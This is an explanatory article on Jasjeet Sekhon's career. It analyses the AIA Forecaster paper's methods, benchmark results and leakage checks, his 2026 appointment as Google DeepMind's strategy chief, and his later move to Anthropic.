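The AIA Forecaster is an AI system that reads the news and estimates how likely an event is. AIA Labs published a description of it on 10 November 2025, listing Sekhon last of 14 authors. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system was about as accurate as the best human forecasters on a widely used benchmark, but less accurate than prediction markets on a harder one.

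### Judgmental forecasting and the Brier score

A statistical model can predict a house's price from its size and recent sales nearby. It can't easily use a news report that the building next door has started to tilt, although any reader would expect the price to fall. Forecasting from this kind of evidence is called judgmental forecasting. It is most useful for events with few precedents, which give a statistical model little to learn from.

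The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied people who make such forecasts. He found that a small group, whom he called superforecasters, consistently do better than the combined forecasts of a crowd. Experts are often poor forecasters even in their own field.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is (p − o)². An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

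Forecasters do best on this score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 90% scores 0.25.

The main test was ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. A price of 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 implies a probability of about 60%. Other questions are about data such as share prices, inflation and sporting records. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions, and researchers have compared AI systems with them ever since.

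### From ten forecasts to one

The system produces a forecast in four steps:

1. Ten AI agents research the question separately, each running on OpenAI's o3 model. An agent chooses its own search terms, reads the results and searches again if it needs to. It then gives a probability and its reasons.
2. A supervisor agent reads all ten sets of reasons, identifies what the agents disagree about and runs its own searches to settle it.
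3. The supervisor gives a new probability and rates its confidence in the change. If the rating is high, the new probability replaces the average of the ten. Otherwise the average stands.
4. A formula called Platt scaling moves the result away from 50%.

In a made-up example, the question is whether a central bank will cut interest rates by the end of June. Seven agents forecast 60% and the other three forecast 30%, because they place the next meeting in July. The average is 51%. The supervisor looks up the calendar, finds a meeting in June and raises the forecast to 62% with high confidence.

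### Why the system moves forecasts away from 50%

LLMs tend to hedge, so they may estimate 60% when the true chance is 85%. Alur and colleagues think the likely cause is a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers, which may train it to sound cautious. They didn't test this explanation, but found that changing the instructions did little to reduce the hedging.

The paper gives two examples of hedging. In one, o3 calculated a better than 99% chance that a swimming record would go unbroken in any given week, then lowered its forecast to 97% to allow for unlikely events. This example isn't very convincing, since the question covered a month that included the Paris Olympics. In the other, o3 lowered its estimate of the chance that a bond index would rise, from 62% to 60%, partly because of thin summer trading.

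Averaging can also make forecasts too cautious. If ten forecasters each know a different fact that points towards "yes", someone who knew all ten facts would be more confident than the average of their forecasts.

Platt scaling, in the version used here, is

new p = pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 1, the formula leaves every forecast unchanged. Alur and colleagues set a to √3, or about 1.73, a value that Neyman and Roughgarden had proposed in 2022. For the 62% forecast, the formula gives 0.437 ÷ (0.437 + 0.187) = 0.70, or 70%. A forecast of 50% doesn't change, and one of 38% falls to 30%.

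The correction assumes that the original forecasts are too close to 50%. Moving a forecast from 62% to 70% improves its expected score only if such events happen more than 66% of the time. The correction also makes a forecast worse if it was on the wrong side of 50%.

The researchers took the value √3 from earlier work, which kept them from tuning it to the benchmark. It happened to score better on the original ForecastBench questions (0.1076) than a correction fitted to a separate set of questions (0.1104).

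### Level with superforecasters, behind the market

The table shows the Brier scores on four sets of questions.

| Questions | AIA Forecaster | Superforecasters | Market price | o3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, original set (498) | 0.1076 | 0.1110 | – | 0.1221 |
| ForecastBench, updated set (602) | 0.1099 | 0.1152 | – | 0.1262 |
| ForecastBench, market questions only (76) | 0.0753 | 0.0740 | 0.0965 | 0.1096 |
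| MarketLiquid (1,610) | 0.1258 | – | 0.1106 | 0.1324 |

None of the differences between the system and the superforecasters is statistically significant (p = 0.15, 0.09 and 0.43). That doesn't prove the two are equally good. Both did far better than the general public, who scored 0.145 on the original set. The updated set uses the same round of human forecasts, so it isn't really a second confirmation.

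The AI forecasts received a statistical correction, Platt scaling, and the human ones did not, which could make the comparison unfair. Alur and colleagues therefore applied Platt scaling to the superforecasters' forecasts too. The system still scored better, even when the parameter *a* was set to the value that gave the superforecasters their best score.

The lab built the MarketLiquid benchmark from a prediction-market site. It covers politics, economics and technology, but not sport or weather. The system trailed the market price by 0.015, with a p-value of 0.057.

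The 1,610 questions come from 322 markets, because the researchers asked about each one at five dates. Five forecasts about the same event share one outcome, so they contain much less information than forecasts about five separate events. The bootstrap used to compute the p-values appears to treat them as if they were about separate events, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

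### Why a weaker forecaster can still help

On MarketLiquid, a combination of the system's and the market's forecasts beat either alone. The best combination had weights of 0.33 for the system (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47) and 0.67 for the market. It scored 0.106, compared with 0.111 for the market alone.

This can happen when two forecasters make different mistakes. Suppose two events both happen. The market had given them probabilities of 90% and 50%, for an average score of 0.13, and the system had given them 50% and 80%, for 0.145. A weighted average that counts the market twice as much as the system gives about 77% and 60%, for a score of 0.107.

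The improvement suggests that the system used some information that wasn't in the market price, or weighed the same information better. Alur and colleagues didn't report a significance test for the improvement, and the interval for the weight has the same problem with repeated questions. On the 76 ForecastBench market questions, adding the market price afterwards made the forecasts slightly worse, though the system had already been given a price for those.

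### What search and averaging contributed

Earlier studies had found that letting an LLM search the web didn't improve its forecasts. Alur and colleagues got a different result on ForecastBench by changing how the model searched. They compared two commercial search services, with Platt scaling and the supervisor switched off.

| Search method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Service B, three queries written in advance | 0.1217 |
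| Service B, agent chooses each query | 0.1182 |
| Service A, three queries written in advance | 0.1174 |
| Service A, agent chooses each query | 0.1140 |

The weakest search method was hardly better than no search, which may explain the earlier findings. Another explanation is that researchers often gave the model the market price, which already reflects much of the news. On the market questions, a model with no search and no price scored 0.116. Giving it the price improved this to 0.103, but simply repeating the price would have scored 0.096. Search without the price scored 0.085, and search with the price scored 0.075. Dominus found in *The Copier Line* (2026) that the superforecasters had the price too.

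Averaging the forecasts of several agents also improved the score on the original set, from 0.1182 for a single agent to 0.1140 for ten. Most of the gain came from the first five agents. Averaging helps because it moderates extreme forecasts. A forecaster who is equally likely to say 0% or 100% scores 0.5 on average, while always saying 50%, the average of those two forecasts, scores 0.25.

Only the supervisor that could run new searches did better than a plain average of the ten forecasts, scoring 0.1125 (lower is better). An LLM that read the ten forecasts and wrote its own scored 0.1168 because it gave too much weight to unusual ones. When asked to pick the best of the ten instead, it scored 0.1191.

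That gain is small and may not carry over to harder questions. In a separate comparison on MarketLiquid, the system scored slightly better without its supervisor (0.1242) than with it (0.1258). The difference could easily be chance, since LLMs give different answers each time, but the result is no evidence that the supervisor helped there.

### Foreknowledge bias

Most of these tests used events whose outcomes were already known, so the system was supposed to see only information available on the forecast date. Alur and colleagues call it foreknowledge bias when later information gets through, as with an LLM that "forecasts" the 2008 crash.

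An LLM can pick up the answer to a question in training or in a search. Training is easier to rule out. The paper gives two different dates for the end of o3's training data, October 2023 and May 2024, but both are earlier than the questions.

Searches were harder to control, because web pages change after they first appear. When the researchers asked for information about the fashion company Tapestry from before 21 July 2024, a search service returned its share price from July 2025, which came from a live display on the page. The search services also returned the current versions of Wikipedia articles.

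The researchers had another LLM check the search results for leaks, then checked 502 of the results by hand. The LLM had caught 16 leaks, missed 9 and wrongly flagged 65 results. From this they estimated that about 1.65% of all search results contained a leak.

They then tested how much the leaks mattered, again without the supervisor or Platt scaling. The score was initially 0.1159. Removing everything the LLM had flagged raised it to 0.1161. Setting the forecast to 50% for every question with at least five flags raised it to 0.1166.

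These changes are tiny, but neither test accounts for the leaks that the LLM missed. With only 25 leaks in the sample, the share it catches could be from about 45% to 80%. Leaks can also affect a much larger share of questions than of search results, because each question involves many searches. When the researchers tried a different model, OpenAI's OSS-120b, leaks in 17% of its queries affected 57% of the questions. Before they found these leaks, OSS-120b had seemed to be the best model they tested.

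A small number of leaks could therefore explain the system's lead over superforecasters. A leak that turns a typical forecast into a perfect one improves that question's score by about 0.11, so such leaks on 3% of the questions would account for the whole lead of 0.0034. Many more would be needed to explain its lead over the general public.

The best protection is to forecast events that haven't happened yet. From 15 to 21 August 2025, the lab ran the system every night on 250 open prediction markets, without showing it the prices. By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed. The system scored 0.1002 on them and the market price scored 0.1111, a difference too small to be significant with so few events. Without search, the system scored 0.3609, much worse than answering 50% every time.

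This is good evidence that the system could forecast without leaks, and that it needed current news to do so. It doesn't confirm the result against superforecasters, because they took no part in the live test.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, treated all claims based on past events with caution. It didn't accept that any of the analyses had shown a bot to be as good as a superforecaster, but it judged the AIA Forecaster paper the most careful of them.

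### AI forecasting in late 2026

Live results were less favourable to AI when the paper came out. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench, where lower is better, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. These scores adjust for question difficulty, so they can't be compared with the lab's. The models had no access to news. Bastani and colleagues expected AI to match superforecasters in about November 2026.

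In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters, a little sooner than expected. Cassi's system resembles the AIA Forecaster in using repeated searches, several models and another LLM to review their reasoning. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

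Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts were two years old, and that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts as news comes in. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, but its point about old forecasts is fair, and the institute itself had warned that its comparison grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

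Good Judgment also asked whether the leading systems were just copying market prices. GPT-4.5 had done so, and its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In August 2026, Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against those prices. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus thinks it is fair to leave both uncorrected because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, but the institute had singled out Cassi because it topped the leaderboard, so its p-value probably still partly reflects luck.

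Metaculus runs a live contest between its ten best bots and ten professional forecasters. The professionals won by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 their lead had fallen to 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Some sceptics have changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote that a year earlier he hadn't thought bots were close to human performance, but now he did. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wrote in November that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

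Together, these results make it fairly clear that the best AI systems are now about as good as top human forecasters on short-term yes-or-no questions. It is much less clear that their forecasts can be more accurate than market prices.

AIA Labs has since worked on making forecasts logically consistent. Forecasting systems often give contradictory forecasts when related questions are asked separately. For example, a system might give a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 45% chance of winning by at least five, although the second outcome cannot be more likely than the first. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to take the forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions and revise the forecasts together. This improved the Brier score of a GPT-5.1 forecaster by 9.3% on ForecastBench and removed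 more than 80% of the inconsistency.

Platt scaling made the same forecaster 1.7% worse, although it had helped both the AIA Forecaster and the bots on Metaculus. A forecaster that no longer hedges doesn't need this correction. Yuan and colleagues also tried James-Stein shrinkage, which Sekhon had adapted for Facebook's experiments, but it improved the score by only 0.9%.

### Sekhon's role and the link to trading

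Alur and Stadie are listed first on the AIA Forecaster paper and contributed equally. The paper doesn't describe what the other 12 authors did. Sekhon is listed last, a place that in machine learning often goes to the senior researcher who oversaw the project, which would fit his job as chief scientist. This is decent evidence that he could lead a team building an AI system, but not that he designed this one.

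Bridgewater calls the AIA Forecaster the first publicly documented AI system to "verifiably match" expert human forecasters at scale. "Verifiably" is somewhat too strong, because outsiders can't repeat the main test exactly. The lab used its own collection of news and didn't name its search services.

The same web page doesn't say that the forecaster chooses any of the lab's trades, and the paper has no trading results. Its finding that the system adds information to market prices is encouraging for an investor, but a better Brier score doesn't necessarily lead to a profit.

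Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 60 cents, and the system puts the event's probability at 75%. With the weights from MarketLiquid, the combined forecast is about 65%, so buying the contract should earn 5 cents on average. If fees and the gap between buying and selling prices take 3 cents, the average profit falls to 2 cents. Alur and colleagues ignored such costs but noted that a real trader couldn't ignore them.

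The size of the markets is another obstacle. A market needed only 5,000 traded contracts to qualify for the benchmark. At $1 per contract, these would pay out at most $5,000, a negligible amount for a fund with billions of dollars. Bridgewater would have to use the forecasts in much larger markets, such as bonds and currencies, where an investor needs to know how far prices will move as well as whether something will happen.

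In 2025, the system couldn't forecast a number, such as next month's inflation rate, or answer a conditional question, such as what would happen to the president's approval rating in a recession. Alexander still listed conditional forecasts as an open problem for AI a year later. Even a good conditional forecast wouldn't necessarily identify a cause. For example, shares might fall in months when a central bank cuts rates because bad economic news causes both. Sekhon had studied the same confounding problem in medicine and elections.

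## The DeepMind appointment and Hassabis's claim, 2026

Demis Hassabis announced Sekhon's appointment on 18 March 2026 in a LinkedIn post, which Chowdhry reproduces at length in *Google DeepMind*. Hassabis began with the founding of DeepMind in 2010 and the belief that AGI would be the most transformative technology ever invented. He wrote that it could speed up science and medicine, but that the challenges were enormous and "thoughtfulness and foresight" would be critical to bringing it safely into the world. He presented the hire as part of DeepMind's contribution to that effort, and said Sekhon would partner with him "on strategy cutting across research, commercialisation, policy and more".

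Business Today took this to mean that Sekhon would be responsible for the company's research, commercialisation and policy. That overstates his role, since Hassabis described a partner on strategy and DeepMind already had people running its research and products. A strategy chief needs to know enough about each area to weigh one against another, for example when a product is ready to sell but the safety researchers want another month of tests. That is a lower standard than being able to run each area, and it seems the fairer one to judge him by.

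Sekhon responded with his own post that Thursday, according to CRN. He wrote that he was joining because he believed DeepMind was "the frontier lab best positioned to develop AGI safely to empower humans". (A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI models.) He also promised to guide the technology responsibly. In the passages CRN quoted, he didn't explain why he ranked DeepMind above its rivals.

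When Sekhon joined, Google had narrowed the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic, and its shares had nearly doubled in a year, Sen reported.

### The seat on Bridgewater's board

Sekhon gave up his jobs at Bridgewater but joined its board of directors. The seat was new, although Business Today wrote that he would "remain" on the board. Bob Prince, a chief investment officer who had worked at the firm for four decades, had recently become the board's chair.

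The seat suggests that Sekhon left on good terms and that the firm still wanted his advice. It also created a possible conflict of interest, because DeepMind's strategy chief would presumably know about Google's unannounced models and spending plans, and Bridgewater trades stocks and publishes forecasts about the technology industry. Google expected to invest $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, more than a quarter of the $650 billion that Bridgewater projected for the four biggest spenders, so early knowledge of a change in that plan would be valuable to any fund. Companies usually handle such conflicts by restricting what a director can discuss or vote on. Hassabis's post did not mention any such restrictions.

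### The reason Hassabis gave

Hassabis called Sekhon "uniquely experienced for this role" because he had been chief scientist and head of AI at Bridgewater and was now joining Bridgewater's board. Hassabis didn't mention the professorships, the statistical methods, the election research or the AIA Forecaster. Journalists or Sekhon himself mentioned most of the other qualifications in the coverage.

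| Qualification | Who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Chief scientist and head of AI at Bridgewater | Hassabis |
| Seat on Bridgewater's board | Hassabis |
| Co-founding AIA Labs, which manages billions of dollars | Sekhon, quoted by CRN |
| Professorships at Harvard, Berkeley and Yale | CRN, Sen and Business Today |
| Experience of using AI on a large scale at a major hedge fund | Chowdhry |

Sekhon was only just taking up the board seat, so it can't count for much as experience. That leaves the Bridgewater jobs, which are relevant but cover the commercial part of the role much better than the policy part. Most of his published research had nothing to do with those jobs.

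Hassabis's LinkedIn post was a welcome message, so he may have had more reasons than he gave. Employers also rarely describe a new executive as one of several good candidates, so the word "uniquely" is weak evidence by itself. The claim has to be tested against Sekhon's record.

### Judging research without having built a frontier model

A large part of research strategy at an AI company is deciding which projects get computing power and staff. For example, two teams might want the same chips for the next three months, and one might report that its new training method raised a benchmark score by 2 points.

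Sekhon is well prepared for the first questions to ask about this. If the team tried 40 versions and reported the best one, part of the 2 points is probably luck, which is the problem he worked on with Facebook's researchers. If the new model also had more training data than the old one, the comparison is confounded. The benchmark itself may be faulty, as many were in the 2025 study of AI agent tests he co-wrote. A company that spends billions of dollars based on such comparisons could save a lot of money by making fewer mistakes with them.

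Statistics can help determine whether the method will still work in a model 100 times larger, but this also takes experience of training very large models, and Sekhon had no known record of that. He had worked on neural networks, and his lab had trained some specialised models, but the frontier models he used were built by other companies. The AIA Forecaster ran on OpenAI's o3, and the chatbots in his persuasion study ran on Anthropic's Claude.

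DeepMind had plenty of people who could fill this gap. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, had been there for 13 years and had led work on WaveNet, which generates speech, and DQN, which learned to play Atari video games. A strategist can rely on colleagues like him for technical judgement, but when two of them disagree, a strategist who has never trained such a model has less basis for deciding who is right.

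On balance, his record is strongest in research. It shows that he can tell whether a result is real, an ability less common among executives than enthusiasm for AI. It doesn't show that he could have chosen DeepMind's next model design, but the job as Hassabis described it probably didn't require him to.

### From one fund to 950 million users

Sekhon's work at AIA Labs is the best evidence of his experience with commercialisation. He helped to build a system that investors trusted with billions of dollars, while many AI researchers have never taken an idea as far as paying clients. He worked on the system from the start, which would have exposed him to choices about hiring, data and which models to buy.

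The fund is a very different business from Google's, though. It sells one product to a small number of large investors, while the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026, according to Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Each extra user requires computing power, so Google, unlike a macro fund, has to decide how much to give away, what to charge for and whether to show adverts. It also has to consider children, and people who believe whatever a chatbot tells them.

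The amounts of money differ too. A $4.5 billion fund that charges the traditional hedge-fund fees of 2% a year plus 20% of profits would earn about $189 million in a year when it returned 11%, with $90 million from the annual fee and about $99 million from the share of profits. Google Cloud, which sells access to Gemini models among many other things, had revenue of $17.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or about $192 million a day.

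Some lessons about costs and customers carry over despite a difference in scale. A bigger limitation is that Sekhon had no investing responsibilities at Bridgewater, though this matters less for a strategy adviser than it would for the head of a product division.

His statistical work is more relevant to consumer products than his job title at Bridgewater suggests. Internet companies decide what to release by testing versions on their users, and he helped develop methods for analyzing these tests before they end and for comparing many versions at once. But the reports of his appointment don't mention him running a consumer product.

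He and Jensen had also considered the economics of the industry in their note on DeepSeek, which covered both the growing demand for computing power and the risk that rivals would quickly match a leading model. This was useful preparation, because an AI company has to weigh the two when deciding how much to spend.

### Policy research without a policy job

Sekhon has a doctorate in government and spent two decades studying elections, health programmes and how to tell whether a policy works. Few people in senior jobs at AI companies are likely to know as much about evaluating policies. In 2025 he co-wrote a study of whether chatbots could sway voters, a risk that an AI company's policy staff would have to deal with.

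Sekhon had done research on policy, but CRN, Sen, Business Today and Chowdhry mention no post in government or at a regulator. The closest he came to making policy in his earlier career was as an outsider, when he served as an unpaid expert witness over the Florida ballot and when he joined other researchers in criticising England's plans for its Cancer Drugs Fund.

In another made-up example, a government proposes a law requiring companies to test every new model's ability to persuade voters before releasing it. Sekhon could explain why a test that asks people to rate how persuasive a text seems would be useless, and design a better one. DeepMind would also have to decide whether to support the law, which officials to approach and what to offer them, and predict how its competitors would react. A former minister or regulator would have more experience with those judgments but might accept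 the useless test.

His skills overlapped somewhat with what governments need from AI companies, because any rule about dangerous models depends on tests that measure the danger correctly, and his work on benchmarks and experiments is valuable for such tests. Still, policy is the part of the role for which he had the most relevant knowledge but the least practical experience, and the Bridgewater jobs that Hassabis cited added little to that experience.

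### What "uniquely" would require

If "uniquely experienced" means only that nobody else had the same career, it is true but uninformative, because almost every executive's career is unique when described in enough detail.

The stronger meaning is that nobody else was as well prepared for this job. To support that, Hassabis would have had to compare Sekhon with other possible candidates, such as someone who had run a large AI product, a senior technology regulator, or a researcher who had trained frontier models and then started a company, but he named no one for comparison.

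The reason Hassabis gave also applies to someone else from Bridgewater. David Ferrucci, the former head of IBM's Watson team, worked on AI at the firm for about nine years and had experience at a large technology company, which Sekhon lacked. Sekhon has the stronger record in statistics and policy research, and the AIA fund opened after Ferrucci left. The case for Sekhon therefore depends on a combination of qualifications, most of which Hassabis did not mention.

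That combination is probably rare. Suppose there are 10,000 people senior enough for the job. Of these, 1% have developed important statistical methods, 5% have helped turn AI into a commercial product and 2% have done serious research on public policy. If the three were unrelated, the expected number of people with all of them would be

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1

The percentages are invented, and the real number would be higher because people who are good at statistics are more likely than others to work on AI and on policy research. But the group would be small even under generous assumptions.

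A rare combination isn't necessarily the best one, because it helps only to the extent that the job uses all of its parts. Someone who had trained frontier models and negotiated with governments would also have a rare combination. It would have been fair to call Sekhon "unusually well prepared", especially for questions of evidence. The reason Hassabis gave for calling him "uniquely experienced" didn't justify so strong a claim, and probably no other reason would have.

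None of the four reports of the appointment quoted an outside critic or supporter. Sen's remark that Sekhon had held no investing responsibilities came closest to a reservation, but Sen presented it as a fact about the job.

### Hassabis steps back in August

Hassabis, whom Sekhon had come to work with, stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind 20 weeks later, on 5 August 2026. He became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while continuing to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. No one succeeded him as DeepMind chief executive. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as senior vice president, reporting to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet.

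Hassabis told staff that he felt AGI was close and that he wanted time to focus on the big picture. He called his new job a "strategic role". Pichai wrote that Hassabis had already been spending a lot of his time on work outside the company, and that the two had been discussing such a change for a long time. Hassabis may therefore have already had the change in mind when he hired a strategy chief in March, though neither man wrote that.

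After the change, Kavukcuoglu oversaw Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app teams, which together cover most of research and commercialisation. Hassabis kept what he called strategic and global AGI matters, which are closer to policy, and would advise on the rest. Sekhon's original job had been to help one person with authority over all three areas, and no one at DeepMind had that authority any more, though a chief strategy officer could still have been useful to either man.

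The two notes to staff didn't mention Sekhon or explain who would work with the chief strategy officer. That isn't strong evidence that he had lost influence, because the notes named very few people below the top and Hassabis referred to the rest of the executive team as a group.

By then Google's position also looked weaker than it had in March. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google's next flagship model, had missed its planned June launch. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Gemini, had gone to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had gone to Anthropic. On the day of the reshuffle, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, announced that he was leaving after 27 years to start a company with three other well-known Google researchers. Alphabet's shares fell about 5%. But Pichai pointed to strong demand for Gemini and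 told staff that Google had the talent and computing power to compete.

### Sekhon leaves for Anthropic

On Monday 16 November, Sekhon announced on X that he was leaving for Anthropic. He had been DeepMind's strategy chief for at most eight months. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the hire, according to the Chinese financial news agency Cailianshe (财联社) in *谷歌DeepMind战略主管Jasjeet Sekhon跳槽加入Anthropic* (2026). Cailianshe reported that he was about to join, while Jiemian News and the business outlet Yicai (第一财经), in *谷歌DeepMind首席战略官Jasjeet Sekhon加入Anthropic* (2026), reported that he had already joined.

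The three reports give no reason for his departure. He left about 15 weeks after Hassabis stepped back and may have felt that the job had changed too much, but the timing is equally consistent with a better offer, doubts about Google's progress or a wish to return to research. Sekhon had written in March that DeepMind was the lab best placed to develop AGI safely. His move to a competitor might mean that he had changed his mind, but he could also have left while still holding that view.

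Many others had made the same move. According to figures from the talent-data company Zeki, published in Fortune (2026), 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the 12 months to August went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind was still hiring about two such people for each one it lost, down from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023.

Anthropic's ratio in 2025 was 22 to 1. The comparison with DeepMind makes DeepMind look worse than it should, because the figures cover different periods and a fast-growing company will have a high ratio even if its staff leave at an ordinary rate. The figures don't include Sekhon, because he was an executive and left after Zeki had collected the data. They show that Anthropic was a common destination, which makes his choice less surprising but doesn't explain it.

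### Epistemic rigour

In his post, as the Chinese reports translated it, Sekhon described his new work as getting the Claude models to practise epistemic rigour and stick to it. Epistemic rigour means believing things only as strongly as the evidence justifies. The reports don't give him a job title or describe his methods.

A rigorous model has to be calibrated. If it gives a probability of 80% to each of 100 claims, about 80 of them should turn out to be true. Calibration isn't enough, because a model that answered 50% to every question could be perfectly calibrated on a balanced set of questions without giving the user any useful information. The model also has to find the relevant evidence and identify flaws in it, such as confounding.

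This fits Sekhon's record more closely than the DeepMind job did. He had spent his career finding flaws in evidence, and his lab had used Platt scaling to correct the hedging of OpenAI's model after it was trained. Anthropic trains its own models, so he could try to remove the hedging during training. That may be difficult if the hedging does come from training on people's ratings, since people don't always rate the most rigorous answer highest.

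It is unclear whether Sekhon is still on Bridgewater's board. He was a member in June 2026, and the three reports of his move mention only his earlier jobs at the firm. If he has kept the seat, a Bridgewater board member now works for one of the companies whose models AIA Labs uses, and in which Jensen was an early investor.
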